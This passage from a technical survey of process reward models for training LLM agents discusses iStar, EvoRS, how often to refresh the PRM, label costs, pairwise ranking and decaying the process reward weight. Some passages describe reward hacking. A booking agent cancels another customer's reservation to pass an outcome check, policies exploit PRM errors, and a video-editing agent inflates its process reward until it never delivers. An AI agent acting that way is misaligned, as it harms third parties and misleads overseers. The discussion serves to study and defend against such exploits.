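*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces iStar, which adapts the method to agents. It scores whole steps, while PRIME scores each token. iStar's reference model is the previous version of the policy, π_old, so it changes as the policy trains.

For the update, iStar pairs a better rollout τ⁺ with a worse one τ⁻ from the same task. It assumes that the probability of τ⁺ being the better one is σ(R(τ⁺) − R(τ⁻)) and minimises

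−log σ( R(τ⁺) − R(τ⁻) ).

This is the DPO loss applied to whole rollouts. Its gradient raises the probability under π_φ of every action in the better rollout and lowers it for every action in the worse one. The gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(R(τ⁺) − R(τ⁻)), so it becomes small once the PRM scores the better rollout well above the worse one.

A single pair of rollouts therefore can't show which step made the difference, although the pushes on steps common to both largely cancel. In the Burj Khalifa example, this cancellation would make the bad calculation stand out from the searches. The PRM starts with no more information than an outcome reward has, but it can still help by applying what it learns from one batch to the next and from one task to similar ones.

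The moving reference also keeps the reward from reinforcing the same change indefinitely. Suppose the old policy searches 50% of the time, the PRM gives searching a probability of 60%, and β is 0.05, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The reward for searching is then 0.05 × ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ +0.009. If the policy later searches 80% of the time and the PRM stays at 60%, the reward becomes 0.05 × ln(0.6/0.8) ≈ −0.014. With the original policy as the reference, it would still be +0.009.

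iStar subtracts the mean from the PRM's step scores and divides by their standard deviation, both computed over all steps in a group of rollouts, then adds the result to the usual outcome advantage with equal weight. As in GRPO, this normalisation can magnify trivial differences, such as noise in the scores of a PRM that has learned nothing yet.

Liu and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter agents in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and VisualSokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Success rates are averages of three runs:

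| Training | WebShop (%) | VisualSokoban (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| Outcome reward only (RLOO) | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| PRIME | 81.5 | not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| iStar with RLOO | 86.5 | 91.7 |

RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, much as GRPO does. GiGPO has no PRM and compares actions that different rollouts took in the same state. On WebShop, GiGPO's runs varied by 3.9 points and iStar's by 2.8, so the 2.4-point gap between them could be due to chance. iStar's lead in the puzzle is clearer. All these figures are somewhat too high because they are the best validation scores from each run.

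Each ablation was run once. On WebShop, outcome reward alone gave 76.6% and iStar gave 89.1%. Scoring tokens instead of steps gave 82.0%, and adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before calculating advantages gave 81.3%. In the puzzle, the game's own step rewards, such as a point for each box on a target, raised success only from 85.9% to 87.5%, compared with 93.0% for iStar.

In a third test, agents with private goals held conversations, and GPT-4o scored how well they achieved those goals. In the hard scenarios, scores rose by 0.14 and 0.48 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or about 2% and 7% in relative terms. Liu and colleagues report these gains as 14% and 48%.

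These tests show that a constantly updated PRM can help an agent. None of them included a frozen version of iStar's PRM, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from updating it.

### Revising a judge's instructions

When the PRM is a prompted judge model, a refresh can change its instructions without retraining the model. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated this for judges that score writing and roleplay. Its reward system consists of criteria, ways of scoring them (such as a graded score, a checklist or a deduction for a specific flaw), and rules for combining the scores. Every five training steps, a designer model looks at recent responses and how the system scored them.

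The designer diagnoses the main fault and proposes several repairs. For example, if all responses to a prompt get nearly the same score, the designer may propose new criteria if the existing ones are too general, or another way of scoring if the scores have reached the top of the scale. The program then runs the current system and each proposed repair on the same recent responses. It adopts the repair that best corrects the faulty scores while leaving accurate scores alone and preserving the differences between responses. If no repair is better, it keeps the current system.

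The results below come from a 4-billion-parameter policy, and three other models judged its final responses:

| Reward system | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed general criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| The final EvoRS system, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

In the last row, using EvoRS's final judge from the start scored 5 points worse in roleplay than EvoRS itself. This suggests that the useful criteria change as the policy learns, since a judge that was simply better should have worked at least as well from the start. The differences in writing are small. Always adopting a new version, even when none was better, lowered the score by 1.8 points in roleplay and 0.2 in writing.

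Li, Chen and colleagues have not tested EvoRS on agents that use tools, but the replay step would carry over easily. Suppose an agent has begun to repeat successful searches because its judge rewards every well-formed query. The developer could add a deduction for duplicate searches to the judge's instructions, a criterion for what each search added, or both, and score the same 200 rollouts with each version. Because the rollouts are identical, any change in the scores comes from the instructions. But the policy that produced those rollouts has never trained against the new instructions, so a replay can confirm that a change closes the old loophole but can't show whether it opens another. A short training run against the new version would test that.

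### A comparison with equal data

A robot study comes closer to separating the effect of refreshing the reward model from the effect of extra data. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to estimate a robot arm's chance of success from camera images. They compared two versions with the same total amount of training. In the adapted version, the reward model learned from 50 rollouts of the starting policy, and the policy trained on its rewards. The reward model then learned from 50 rollouts of the improved policy, and the policy trained again. In the fixed version, the reward model trained once on the same 100 rollouts before the policy trained.

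| Successes out of 50 | Moving a carrot from a conveyor to a plate | Stacking shuttlecocks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 32 | 30 |
| Adapted reward, first round | 35 | 38 |
| Adapted reward, second round | 42 | 43 |
| Fixed reward | 36 | 39 |

Across both tasks, the adapted reward led to 85 successes in 100 trials, and the fixed reward led to 75. The standard error of that difference is 5.6 points, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Eight of the ten extra successes came in unfamiliar conditions, and seven of those eight came in trials with the object farther away or in a new position.

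Half of the fixed reward model's data came from the improved policy, so it was less stale than a PRM frozen before training, which would have had no such data. This should make the test harder for the adapted version. But the two versions also differed in how they trained the policy, with one using two stages and the other using one. To isolate the effect of the reward model, Wu and colleagues would have needed a third version that trained the policy in two stages but kept the reward model unchanged after the first.

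### How often to refresh

The refresh intervals in these studies range from a single training step to several hundred:

| Study | Interval | Source of new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Liu and colleagues | Every training step | Outcomes of the training rollouts |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | Every 5 training steps | A designer model's diagnosis |
| Choudhury | About 400 training steps | Average outcomes of new rollouts |
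| Wu and colleagues | Every 50 rollouts | Outcomes of those rollouts |

With a fixed budget for labels, frequent refreshes leave less data for each. Suppose the developer can afford 400 labelled examples of searching over the whole run. During the run, the true chance of success after a search rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.8 as the agent learns to read results. If each refresh uses only its own share of the examples, the two sources of error move in opposite directions:

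| PRMs trained over the run | Examples for each | Largest error from age | Standard error from few examples (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Four to eight PRMs would be a sensible choice here. Refreshes should be more frequent if the policy changes quickly, and fewer and larger if outcomes are noisy. The calculation leaves out selection, which favours shorter intervals because training also exploits a new PRM's errors.

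Retraining at a fixed interval is simple but can waste labels when little has changed. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest revising once enough evidence of failure has built up, though they haven't tried it. For a learned PRM, the natural trigger is a drop in agreement on the audit that uses fresh continuations.

### What to do with old data

Keeping old rollouts in the training data reduces noise and preserves examples of mistakes the policy no longer makes. Without these examples, a new PRM may score an old exploit too highly, and the policy can learn it again. If the labels mark whether a step is correct, the developer can usually keep them all, but old estimates of the policy's chance of success need more care because the policy has since changed.

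One compromise is to give older batches less weight. In the earlier search example, pooling four old batches with a new one made searching look no better than answering from memory. If each batch counts half as much as the one after it, the weights from newest to oldest are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the estimated value of searching rises from 0.4 to 0.56. Searching now correctly ranks first, and the estimate is about as precise as one from 2.8 equally weighted batches.

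Another option is to relabel old data, as Choudhury does in InversePRM, a variant that learns from an expert's actions instead of outcomes. Its PRM learns to tell expert steps from the agent's own by the difference Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state, a′ the next action and γ a discount on later rewards. The method keeps the steps of all earlier policies as negative examples, but in every round it replaces each a′ with an action from the current policy. This keeps the old states useful and the policy-dependent part of the label current. With 10,000 expert demonstrations, the success rate reached 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two.

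### What fresh labels cost

Take a run of 400 training steps with 128 rollouts per step. If each rollout uses 131,000 tokens, as in the software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, the agent processes 400 × 128 × 131,000 ≈ 6.7 billion tokens. Suppose the developer wants four refreshes:

| Labels for each refresh | Extra tokens for four refreshes | Compared with the run |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of rollouts the run has already produced | none | 0% |
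| A judge model reads 500 recent rollouts | 0.26 billion | 4% |
| The policy completes 10,000 new rollouts | 5.2 billion | 78% |
| The policy continues 8 times from 10 steps in each of 500 recent rollouts | 10.5 billion | 156% |

The last row assumes that a continuation takes half a rollout on average. The method in that row yields only 5,000 labelled steps per refresh, and with eight continuations per step, each label has a standard error of up to 0.18. The figures exclude PRM training. An implicit PRM as large as the policy roughly doubles the compute needed for model updates and requires memory for a second model, but it needs no extra tool calls. Choudhury's 10,000 rollouts are more useful than the table suggests, because they also supply the states his policy trains on.

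Outcomes are easy to collect but very noisy as labels for single steps. If a state has a 50% chance of success, a label from one rollout is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Wu and colleagues reduce this noise by training each prediction towards the model's own prediction for the next moment. Only the last prediction is trained directly on the outcome. If the next prediction will be 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, the label's standard deviation drops to 0.1.

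In simulated robot tasks, predictions trained this way followed progress through successful demonstrations much more closely than predictions trained on raw outcomes (0.84 against 0.37, where the maximum is 1). They were slightly less accurate about the final result, with a mean squared error of 0.06 against 0.04. One risk of the method is that a wrong prediction late in a rollout spreads to the labels of earlier steps.

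A PRM that learns continuously from outcomes is similar to PPO's value network, which estimates V(s). When the only reward comes at the end, both predict the chance of success, so a separate PRM may not be worth the trouble. Wu and colleagues compared the two on one set of simulated tasks, running each method once. PPO with outcome rewards got worse during training, while PPO with their reward model improved steadily. But they had already trained the reward model for these tasks on 1,600 earlier rollouts, more than the 1,280 in the PPO run. The advantage may therefore come from the earlier data.

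### When the labels share the blind spot

Retraining on outcomes assumes that the outcome check is right. Suppose a travel agent's task counts as a success if the requested booking exists at the end. The agent discovers that it can free up a seat by cancelling another customer's booking, and the check doesn't detect this. Each refresh trains the PRM to predict success after the cancellation. The PRM predicts its labels perfectly, and the audit with fresh continuations misses the error because it counts successes with the same check.

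Milder versions of this problem are common. Fan and colleagues found that some steps in successful rollouts are incorrect, and iStar's update makes those steps more probable whenever their rollout is the better of a pair. If a step leads to failure more often than to success, other rollouts will correct its score, but a useless step that doesn't harm the outcome can keep its credit indefinitely.

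The only protection is a second source of labels with different weaknesses. Developers could check a small sample of highly scored steps at every refresh, using either human reviewers or a judge model with access to the full state of the environment. In the booking example, comparing the whole database before and after the rollout would expose the cancellation. A few hundred checks are too few to train a PRM but enough to find a common exploit. If 2% of the highly scored steps use it, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them.

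### Stability and the case against PRMs

Updating the PRM during training can also make training less stable, because the policy has to follow a reward that keeps changing. In Liu and colleagues' WebShop runs, PRIME kept up with iStar early on, then stalled and fluctuated sharply. They attribute this to PRIME's token-level scores. iStar updates its PRM just as often but improved steadily, so frequent updates alone can't be the cause.

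Implicit PRMs that learn from pairs can run short of training data as the policy improves, because a task provides a pair only if some of its rollouts succeed and others fail. With eight rollouts per task, fewer than 1% of tasks provide no pair at a 50% success rate, but 43% provide none at 90% and 66% provide none at 95%. The PRM then learns less from each batch while the policy continues to change. Adding harder tasks restores the supply of pairs.

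Changing the PRM also makes the training curves harder to interpret. If the average process reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a refresh, the policy may have improved, or the new PRM may give higher scores to the same behavior. The developer can check by scoring a fixed set of a few hundred rollouts with both versions. If the new PRM scores those rollouts 0.08 higher on average, most of the rise came from the PRM. The developer should also keep the previous PRM and the policy checkpoint from before each refresh, so that they can undo a failed refresh and lose only the training steps since then.

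Cost has been the most influential objection to retraining in practice. DeepSeek-AI's 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1 gave it as one reason for not using PRMs. Cui and colleagues similarly concluded that, for PRMs that need step labels, the labels are hard to define and too expensive to collect during training, and a separate training stage adds further cost. They estimate that labelling steps by continuation takes about ten times as many rollouts as checking final answers.

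Implicit PRMs remove most of that expense, but they still have to improve on the outcome reward by enough to justify a second model. On WebShop, PRIME added 4 points to RLOO's success rate and iStar added 9. DeepSeek-R1 trained mainly on problems it could answer in a single response without tools, where generating more rollouts is an easy alternative to better credit assignment. For an agent with 64 turns per rollout and slow or costly tools, extra rollouts take much more time or money, so it is easier to justify a PRM that learns from the rollouts the agent has already produced.

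## Using the PRM only to rank steps

A developer who can't retrain the PRM can still use it for off-policy ranking, which is easier than estimating the chance of success. Here, a PRM trained on steps from an earlier or different policy is used only to rank candidate actions in the same situation. The agent proposes several next steps and takes the one with the highest PRM score. The scores can be wrong about the chance of success, as long as they put the candidates in the right order.

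### Which errors leave the order intact

Suppose the agent in the tower example has found the height of the Burj Khalifa and proposes three next steps. The table shows each step's true chance of success under the current policy and the scores it gets from three inaccurate PRMs (all figures are invented).

| Candidate | True chance | PRM A: 0.25 too low | PRM B: half the true value | PRM C: uneven errors |
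|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the Eiffel Tower's height with antennas | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Search for "Eiffel Tower" | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Divide 828 by a height from memory | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Average size of error | | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

PRM C has the smallest errors, but it is the only one that picks the wrong step. An old PRM may well err like PRM A. If training has improved the agent's later turns, and all three candidate steps lead to those turns, the old PRM will score all three steps too low.

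Write each score as the true value Q plus an error e. The PRM puts a better action a₁ above a worse action a₂ whenever

e(a₂) − e(a₁) < Q(a₁) − Q(a₂),

so only the difference between the errors matters. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the true gap is 0.1. If the two errors are unrelated, the PRM gets the order right 64% of the time. If they have a correlation of 0.9, because most of the error comes from the shared situation, it gets the order right 87% of the time.

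This protection only covers methods that compare actions taken from the same state. Online DPO does this when both actions in a pair come from one state. Subtracting the mean of the three scores and dividing by their standard deviation also works, since the true values, PRM A and PRM B all give advantages of 0.91, 0.49 and −1.39. But ordinary GRPO compares rollouts that have reached different states. A PRM that under-rates every state containing the text of a PDF would then penalise the rollouts that opened one, even if it ranked the actions within each state perfectly.

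### Training on values and training on pairs

Squared error and cross-entropy both train a PRM to match an absolute value. With a label Q̂ and a score s, squared error is (s − Q̂)², and cross-entropy is the loss that Choudhury uses for his PRM. The pairwise Bradley-Terry loss takes a better action a⁺ and a worse action a⁻ from the same state and minimises

−log σ( s(a⁺) − s(a⁻) ).

iStar's loss has the same form but compares whole rollouts. Adding the same number to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, so this training never fixes the general level of the scores in a state. A score of 2.1 in one state and 1.4 in another can't be compared.

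Agrawal and colleagues give two examples that show how differently the losses treat the same mistake. In one, the PRM scores a correct step at 0.85 and a plausible wrong step at 0.80. In the other, the scores are 0.40 and 0.45. Working out the losses, with labels of 1 and 0, gives:

| Scores (correct, wrong) | Order | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.80 | right | 0.66 | 1.77 | 0.67 |
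| 0.40, 0.45 | wrong | 0.56 | 1.51 | 0.72 |

Both absolute losses are lower for the pair in the wrong order. The pairwise loss is lower for the pair in the right order, but only slightly, because the scores are close in both cases. In a simulation by Agrawal and colleagues, a network trained on pairs was more accurate on close comparisons than an identical network trained on absolute labels from the same data.

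### An order for the steps of one solution

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, apply ranking in another way. Their Process Q-value Model (PQM) learns to order the steps along a single mathematical solution, using labels that mark each step as correct or wrong. Let Q* be the chance that an ideal policy reaches the right answer after a given step. For correct steps c₁, c₂, … and wrong steps w₁, w₂, …, their theorem says that

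… < Q*(w₂) < Q*(w₁) ≪ Q*(start) < Q*(c₁) < Q*(c₂) < …

The theorem assumes that, after a correct partial solution, the ideal policy is much more likely to take a correct next step than a wrong one. It also assumes that this policy is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct partial solution than from a wrong one.

The proof compares the chance of success at an earlier step with the chance at a later one. Suppose the ideal policy succeeds 90% of the time if the solution is correct at the later step, and 10% of the time if it is wrong. If a solution that is correct at the earlier step stays correct 95% of the time, its chance of success at the earlier step is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. This is below 0.90, so the chance rises as correct steps accumulate. If the policy repairs a wrong solution 5% of the time between the two steps, the chance at the earlier step is 0.05 × 0.9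 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. This is above 0.10, so the chance falls as wrong steps accumulate.

To teach the PRM this order, Li and Li minimise

−(1/|C|) Σ_t log [ exp(s(c_t)) / ( Σ_{q≤t} exp(s(c_q)) + Σ_w exp(s(w) + ζ) ) ],

where |C| is the number of correct steps and the starting point counts as step 0, with a score of 0. Each correct step competes with the correct steps before it and with all the wrong steps. The wrong steps get a head start of ζ, so the PRM has to score them well below the correct ones. A fuller version of the loss also orders the wrong steps among themselves, but it mostly did worse. Li and Li attribute this to their training data, in which automatic labelling had marked every step after the first error as wrong.

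They trained PRMs on the same data with different losses, then had each PRM choose among 128 solutions to each of the 500 problems in MATH500. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution | Squared error | Cross-entropy | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4 | 38.4 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4 | 34.0 | 37.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
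| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4 | 38.0 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |

The paper highlights the gain from 39.8% to 51.4%, but at the same value of ζ, PQM did slightly worse than cross-entropy on the other two models' solutions. At ζ = 4, PQM beat cross-entropy on all three models' solutions, by 2 to 8 points. With 500 problems, differences of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance.

These tests also required the PRM to compare steps from different situations, because each solution's score was its lowest step score. That is a different task from off-policy ranking. Beam search is closer to choosing an agent's next action, because it uses the PRM to choose among partial solutions as the model writes them. In beam search with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PQM reached 31.6%, compared with 26.4% for cross-entropy.

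### Agents that recover from mistakes

Li and Li checked their assumptions on 256 mathematical solutions, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal policy. They sampled 32 continuations from each step. The chance of success was generally above 50% after a correct step and below 15% after a wrong one, which fits the theorem. But they used only results from after the fifth step, because the model that labelled the steps was more likely to correct a mistake earlier on. Correcting mistakes is a normal part of the task for many agents.

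Suppose a web agent clicks the wrong button and then presses "back". Its chance of success might be 0.80 at the start, 0.76 after the wrong click and 0.78 after going back, with two turns used. Pressing "back" is a correct step, so by the theorem it should score above the start, but its true value is lower. Automatic labels like Li and Li's would make this worse. They would mark "back" as wrong because it follows an error, and the loss would then push its score far below the start.

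The two stated assumptions can still hold for this agent, but the theorem fails because its proof also assumes that all correct partial solutions at the same point are equally promising. A correct step that repairs damage therefore counts as much as one that makes progress. Li and Li also assume that an action always has the same result, which is true of adding a line to a proof but not of calling a tool. If a sensible search times out, a sensible second attempt starts with one turn fewer and may be less likely to succeed than the first was.

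Recovery also makes labels harder to interpret. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* treats a wrong step's high Monte Carlo label as noise when it results from the policy later correcting itself. That is right for a PRM that marks correctness, but if the PRM predicts an agent's success, 0.76 is an accurate label for the wrong click. A developer should therefore rank alternative actions in the same state by how often each leads to success, which requires no assumption about how values change along a rollout.

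### Contrastive training

PRISM, the training method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, compares rival steps that follow the same problem and the same earlier steps. It trains the PRM to minimise the pairwise loss on each pair. The human labels in PRM800K yielded about 26,000 pairs. To get more, the team used later steps from the same solution as wrong choices for the current position. For instance, the final answer to an equation may be true but not follow directly from a half-finished derivation. These additions brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new labels.

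The team then sorted the pairs by how much higher the PRM scored the correct step than the wrong one, and trained on the easy pairs first. They discarded pairs that the PRM ranked in the wrong order, because training on them tends to be unstable.

PRISM accepted 47.1% of wrong steps on PRMBench, down from 69.3% for the Qwen PRM it started from, but it also rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.3%. Much of the improvement on wrong steps came from the training loss, since a model trained on absolute labels with the extra data still accepted 67.0% of wrong steps. On ProcessBench, PRISM's F1 was within two points of the original PRM's.

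PRISM had mixed results against the original PRM when each was used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The policy trained with PRISM was more accurate on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems (42.5% versus 31.2%), and on MATH-500 (15.8% versus 14.2%), but less accurate on olympiad problems (4.0% versus 5.0%). The comparison doesn't include the policy's accuracy before training, so it doesn't show whether either PRM helped.

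PRISM also improved the choice among solutions written by a Llama model, whose steps should be less familiar to a PRM from the Qwen family. These gains were especially large, which suggests that contrastive training helps with other policies' steps. But the final choice depended on the size of the scores as well as their order, because the team added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer. For example, two solutions with one answer, scored 0.9 each, beat four with another answer, scored 0.4 each, by 1.8 to 1.6. If every score rises by 0.2, the four win by 2.4 to 2.2.

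Two parts of PRISM's method need changing for agents. First, it labels later steps in a rollout as wrong at an earlier point, but they would often have been good choices there. In the tower example, the agent can look up either building first, but the method would label the Eiffel Tower search as wrong at the start because this rollout did it second. Second, the method discards pairs that the PRM ranks in the wrong order. When the aim is to repair an old PRM, those pairs are the most useful and should be kept.

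### Evidence from agents

In Choudhury's household tasks, each new policy chose among 16 candidate actions at every turn, using a PRM trained on the previous policy's rollouts:

| Policy | PRM learned from | Success without the PRM | Success with best-of-16 | Extra games won out of 134 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | the same policy | 64.9% | 67.9% | 4 |
| After round 1 | the starting policy | 73.9% | 84.3% | 14 |
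| After round 2 | the round-1 policy | 85.8% | 88.8% | 4 |
| After round 3 | the round-2 policy | 88.1% | 91.0% | 4 |

The 14 extra games after round 1 are the best evidence for off-policy ranking. The policy had just trained against the same PRM for 400 steps, until its success stopped rising, yet the PRM could still pick better actions from the policy's candidates. Each of the other gains is small enough to be chance, though all are in the same direction.

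The first row shows the smallest gain relative to the room for improvement, even though its PRM was fully up to date. This is probably because the starting policy rarely proposed a good action in the situations where it was failing. If one proposal in a hundred is good, 16 candidates include a good one only 15% of the time; if one in ten is good, the figure is 81%. Choudhury saw the same pattern with InversePRM. With up to 32 candidates, success rose from 64.9% to 69.0% for the starting policy and from 82.8% to 88.0% for the next one. He concludes that policy quality matters more than the PRM or the number of candidates.

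In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a ranker on agents other than the one whose data it was trained on. They collected the data with a small agent, Phi-3-mini, using tree search, which tries several actions from the same state and records how each turns out. At each state on the best path, they paired the action on that path with the alternative that had the lowest estimated value. They then trained the ranker, a separate model with 1.3 billion parameters, on these pairs using a step-level form of DPO. They chose pairs because a limited search gives only rough values but can still separate good actions from bad ones.

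With this ranker choosing its actions, Phi-3-mini achieved relative improvements of 103% in the WebShop simulation and 75% on HotPotQA. Zhai and colleagues report that the same ranker also helped more advanced agents. So a ranking can carry over from one policy to another, at least when the tasks are the same. The results of the mathematical and web-navigation PRMs on ToolPRMBench show that it doesn't carry over to every kind of task.

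The tree search also avoids a shortage of paired data that Choudhury ran into when he compared the losses. He collected 70,000 rollouts and trained one PRM on absolute values with cross-entropy. He trained another with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of actions from the same state whose estimated values differed by at least a set margin. The policies trained with the two PRMs performed about equally well. He attributes this to the pairwise PRM having much less data, since few states occur more than once and the pairwise method has to discard the rest.

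The result is hard to read as evidence against ranking, because the pairwise PRM did as well with fewer examples. But the shortage of examples is a real drawback. A state includes the whole history, so two rollouts share a state only until they first differ. If, at each turn, they have a 50% chance of taking the same action and getting the same result, only 3% of pairs still share a state after five turns. The available comparisons therefore come mostly from early steps, whose values are the most likely to change as the policy improves. Collecting pairs from later steps requires saving the environment's state at those steps and trying several actions from each one.

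### Does the ranking age more slowly?

Nobody appears to have published a test of how a PRM's ranking accuracy changes as its training data get older. Choudhury's table doesn't pair any policy with both an old and a new PRM, so it can't show how much using an older PRM hurt performance. Cui and colleagues measured a decline in a frozen PRM, but for whole solutions rather than rival steps.

The closest work concerns reward models for whole answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that training with the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't prevent staleness. A reward model that is too simple to be right everywhere will fit the old policy's answers best, and more data from the old policy won't change that. Their remedy is to retrain it on the same pairs, with each pair weighted by

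w = π_now(a⁺) π_now(a⁻) / ( π_old(a⁺) π_old(a⁻) ).

If the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each answer in a pair, that pair counts four times as much. The method needs no new answers or labels, and Ackermann and colleagues report that it produced better policies than standard training on summarisation and chatbot tasks. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also found that training was faster when the reward model kept adapting to the current policy's responses.

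The weights would be much harder to use for an agent's PRM because they would have to include the probability of reaching the state, which is a product over all earlier turns. If the current policy is 10% more likely to take each of 64 steps, the weight is about 446, and a handful of rollouts would dominate the training. The formula also assumes that the better action in a pair stays better. That is reasonable for a human preference between two texts, but which of two actions is better can change as the agent learns.

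Anyone who has kept the PRM from each round could test this directly with fairly little compute. The audit with fresh continuations labels each pair of actions by how often the current policy succeeds after each action, so the labels don't depend on the PRM. One set of 3,200 continuations can therefore measure the ranking accuracy of every saved PRM on the same 200 pairs. Measuring absolute error on those pairs as well would show whether the PRM's rankings stay accurate for longer than its values.

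### Where ranking fails

The simplest failure is a change in the true order, as when the agent learned to read search results and searching overtook memory.

Ranking also doesn't reveal when every candidate is bad. Suppose three calls have true chances of success of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. Even if the PRM orders them correctly, the agent will almost certainly fail. In training, DPO raises the probability of the 0.06 call relative to the others just as it would if that call had a 0.9 chance of success. An accurate absolute score would show that the agent needs to propose something else or ask the user for help.

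Ranking can't correct a habit that all the candidates share. If every candidate repeats an earlier search before doing anything useful, the PRM may overrate the repetition, but the error is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the ranking. The agent then picks the best of several wasteful steps and never learns to stop repeating the search. If one candidate skips the repetition, the same error may lower its rank, even though it is the only efficient step.

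The last danger is repeatedly training the policy on the actions the PRM ranks first. One round of best-of-N makes an action at most N times as likely as it was under the policy. Suppose the PRM always ranks a certain exploit first, and the policy proposes it once in 2,000 tries. Best-of-16 selects it about 0.8% of the time. If the policy learns to imitate the selected actions and the process repeats, the share rises to 12% after the second round and 87% after the third. A best-of-N test can therefore miss a PRM flaw that would ruin a training run.

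The household run in which success fell from 82% to 70% used the PRM only to rank the two actions in each pair. Conditional Reward Modeling likewise reports that a policy exploited a PRM trained to rank steps. Ignoring the size of the scores removes some errors that a policy can exploit, but every update still raises the probability of a step that the PRM wrongly ranks first.

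## Shifting weight from process to outcome reward

A PRM may help the agent early in training even if its scores become unreliable later. A developer can gradually reduce the PRM's share of the reward until the agent learns from outcomes alone, instead of refreshing the PRM. This needs no new labels, and it limits how long the policy can exploit the PRM's errors. But once the PRM's share reaches zero, the agent has no step-level guidance on anything it hasn't yet learned.

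### The combined advantage

Many methods that use both rewards give each step the advantage

A = A_outcome + λ·A_process,

where A_outcome is the same for every step of a rollout, A_process belongs to the single step, and λ is the process weight. Suppose a failed rollout contains a step that the PRM scores highly, with A_outcome = −1 and A_process = 2.5. With λ = 0.5, the sum is −1 + 1.25 = +0.25, and training makes the step more likely. With λ = 0.2, the sum is −0.5, and training makes it less likely. The two terms cancel at λ = 0.4.

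A higher weight on the process reward keeps a sensible search from being penalized for a failure it didn't cause. But if the PRM over-rates a step, the same weight reinforces a mistake that the outcome reward would have discouraged.

The balance also depends on how hard the task is. With eight rollouts per task, an A_process of about 2.5 is the highest possible, and it occurs when one rollout's step scores 1 and the other seven score 0. A_outcome for a failed rollout varies with the number of successes (these figures use the sample standard deviation):

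| Successes out of 8 | A_outcome of a failed rollout | A_process needed to outweigh it at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.35 | 0.71 |
| 4 | −0.94 | 1.87 |
| 7 | −2.47 | 4.95, which is impossible |

A fixed λ therefore gives the PRM the most influence on tasks the agent usually fails, where outcomes do the least to correct the PRM's mistakes.

### The video-editing study

The most direct test of λ on a tool-using agent is in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* by Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), who trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The agent had a shell, eight tools for inspecting pictures and sound, and at most 100 turns. Its tasks were to choose shots, order them, set where each one starts and stops (a rough cut), or add dialogue, music and transitions and render the result (a fine cut). They trained it on 716 tasks from 43 films and tested it on 81 tasks from six other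 films, with four attempts at each.

The PRM was a prompted judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored each turn three times as +1, 0 or −1. A_process compared each turn's average score with those of the other rollouts at the same turn number. The outcome reward came from an automatic comparison with the real trailer, a second judge model (Gemini 3.1 Pro), or both, depending on the task.

Each run lasted 50 updates. One used outcome reward only, one kept λ at 0.5, and one kept it at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it to zero by update 30:

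| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed λ | Decayed λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Ordering shots | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Truncated rollouts | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Tool calls per rollout | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |

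(The figure of 0.46 follows from the overall score and the other three.) With a fixed λ, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns or context before it delivered anything. It chose shots no better than an agent that selects every shot, which would score 0.478.

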